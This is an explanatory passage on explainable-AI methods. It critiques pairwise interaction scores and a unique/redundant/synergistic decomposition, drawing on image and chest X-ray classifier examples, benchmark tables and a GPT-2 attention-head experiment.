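The paper's abstract states that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three kinds of effect, but a remark after the theorem more cautiously describes the result as an exact failure in one minimal case, not a universal impossibility. The remark also extends the problem to functions whose dividends all belong to groups of three or more inputs. An image classifier of this kind would not respond to any single region or pair of regions shown alone on the baseline. A classifier that responds to a dog's ear alone is therefore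 outside the theorem, although larger groups can still affect its pair scores.

Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on the parity task and report that their method recovered up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores. By the theorem, the ratio for exact Shapley interaction scores should be only 2, because the full effect is 1/2 and each pair gets 1/4. The larger ratio could arise if positive and negative scores from different inputs cancelled before the comparison. The larger ratio is not evidence that a pair score for a single input loses nearly all of the effect.

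### Three numbers for each region

Their alternative replaces the pair score with three numbers for each region. It adapts Hi-Fi, a method that Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, introduced for regression. The analyst measures how much a region improves the prediction in many contexts, then takes its smallest gain, its largest gain and its gain alone:

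- **Unique:** the smallest gain.
- **Redundant:** the gain alone minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain minus the gain alone.

The three parts add up to the largest gain. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues fit a new model to each set of inputs, so their gains show what a model could learn from those inputs. Aghilar and colleagues instead mask the input to a fixed classifier, so their gains show what that classifier uses.

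The following table applies the decomposition to the ear, muzzle and fur, using gains in the "dog" logit.

| Region | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Muzzle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fur | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fur has both a redundant and a synergistic part, which a single signed number could not show. But the ear and muzzle have no redundant part, even though they partly duplicate each other when the fur is visible. The decomposition misses this because neither region's gain is ever smaller than its gain on its own. The numbers also don't show which regions work together.

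In the same paper, Aghilar and colleagues record two numbers that are more useful for a pair map: the largest positive and the largest negative difference that a pair reaches in any context. For the ear and muzzle, these are 1.5 and −0.5 (the paper drops the minus sign), so a map could show that the two regions reinforce each other in some contexts and duplicate each other in others.

The three-part decomposition adds little when an image has only two regions. For the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, Van Santen and colleagues prove that with two sources, redundancy and synergy are the negative and positive parts of one signed number. The same is true of gains on masked images, because each region's only non-empty context is the other region.

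Aghilar and colleagues measure gains as reductions in prediction error rather than increases in a logit. For parity, each input then has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2, whether the number of "on" inputs is odd or even. This consistency comes partly from using the error, since the Shapley interaction index computed on error reductions would also give every pair +1/4 in both cases.

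However, using the error can make an additive classifier appear to have interactions. Suppose two regions each add 1 to the output, the correct output is 2, and the error is the squared distance from it. The error is 4 with neither region, 1 with one and 0 with both. Each region reduces the error by 3 alone but by only 1 when the other is present, so the decomposition gives each region a redundant part of 2, even though the regions do not interact in the output.

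The method also recovered redundancy poorly in a test where the correct answer was known. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on data with eight inputs, including a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The correlation between the estimates and the correct roles was 0.98 for the unique part and 0.85 for the synergistic part, but only 0.19 for the redundant part. For pairs, it was 0.91 for synergy and 0.26 for redundancy. This may be because a network trained on two duplicate inputs can learn to use just one of them.

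### The chest X-ray test

Aghilar and colleagues tested the decomposition on a DenseNet-121 that detects diseases in chest X-rays. They used 880 images with boxes marking the disease, a 14-by-14 grid of patches and 1,000 sampling steps per image. The pointing game measures the share of images in which a map's highest point lies inside the box. The overlap score compares the top-ranked area with the box. Lower is better for deletion AUC, as with the earlier deletion scores.

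| Map | Pointing game | Overlap with box | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part decomposition | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.269 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.142 | 0.332 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.114 | 0.294 |
| Plain gradient | 0.433 | 0.145 | 0.315 |
| Random | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.309 |

The decomposition improved deletion AUC to 0.269, from 0.332 for Grad-CAM. Its pointing-game score did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM's, and its overlap score was slightly but significantly worse.

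Grad-CAM is a weak baseline for deletion because even a random map did better. The method improved on Integrated Gradients, the best of the other maps, by 0.025, compared with 0.063 over Grad-CAM. The plain gradient was much better at pointing to the disease. All three measures need only a ranking of areas, so the test does not show whether the method separated redundancy from synergy in the X-rays.

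### Extreme values from sampled contexts

A patch in a 14-by-14 grid has $2^{195}$ contexts, so 1,000 sampling steps cover almost none of them. The smallest gain in a sample can't be lower than the true minimum, and the largest can't be higher than the true maximum. If the gains are exact, sampling never underestimates the unique part and never overestimates the redundant or synergistic part. Aghilar and colleagues therefore treat the unique part as an upper bound. A positive value doesn't prove that a patch contributes anything unique, because an unsampled context could have a lower gain.

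Noise in the gains has the opposite effect. Suppose a region has the same true gain in every context, but 500 sampled gains have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the largest gain will be about 0.30 too high and the smallest about 0.30 too low. If the region's gain on its own is exact, the decomposition then gives a region with no interactions redundant and synergistic parts of about 0.30 each. Sampling 5,000 contexts raises both to about 0.37. As with the top pairs on a map, remeasuring the selected contexts with fresh fills reduces this bias.

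Even an exact extreme can mislead. A region that reaches its largest gain in one strange masked image gets the same synergistic part as a region that reaches it in half of all contexts. Reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gains would show how common the large and small gains are.

A step-by-step search for the extreme contexts can miss synergy. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues add one input at a time to the context and stop when the change in the gain could be due to chance. On both their public datasets, one of wine quality and one of simulated particle measurements, this gave the same results as checking every context. However, Van Santen and colleagues show that such a search finds no synergy for the parity of three inputs, because adding just one of the other two inputs changes nothing.

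### Sentences that a pair score supports

A pair score supports a statement about how the classifier's output changes when the analyst masks two regions. For the ear and muzzle, and assuming a black baseline, an analyst could write:

- "With no other region visible, the ear and muzzle together raise the 'dog' logit by 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects."
- "With the fur visible, they raise it by 0.5 less than that sum."
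- "Averaged over these two contexts, the ear adds 0.5 more to the logit when the muzzle is visible."

The sentences in the next table need further evidence.

| Sentence | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The score is zero, so the regions do not interact." | The differences in separate contexts |
| "The score is negative, so the classifier could do without one of the regions." | The output with each region removed |
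| "The score is positive, so the classifier needs both regions." | The output with each region removed |
| "The disease affects both of these areas of the lung." | Medical evidence from outside the classifier |
| "A unit in the network combines the ear and the muzzle." | Measurements inside the network |

A chest X-ray classifier might respond jointly to a patch of lung and a hospital's printed marker. A high score for that pair would correctly reflect the classifier's behavior, even though the marker has nothing to do with the disease.

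Synergy in real data doesn't prove a joint cause. In an example from Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues, two inputs have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a hidden quantity that adds to the target, and −0.5 with each other. Alone, they explain 25% and 9% of that quantity's variance, but together they explain 65%. The relation is linear, and the synergy comes entirely from the correlation between the inputs. Van Santen and colleagues point out that claiming two sources act jointly on a target requires assumptions from outside the data, including a causal order and the absence of hidden common causes.

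Two networks can give the same output for every masked image but compute it differently. One might have a unit that responds only to a complete face, while the other detects the ear and muzzle separately and combines them in a later layer. To study these internal parts, an analyst has to change them directly. Aghilar and colleagues did this with 10 attention heads in the language model GPT-2, where attention heads pass information between words. They replaced the heads' outputs with their average values, testing all 1,024 combinations of heads. One head had a gain of −0.02 alone but a synergistic part of 0.46.
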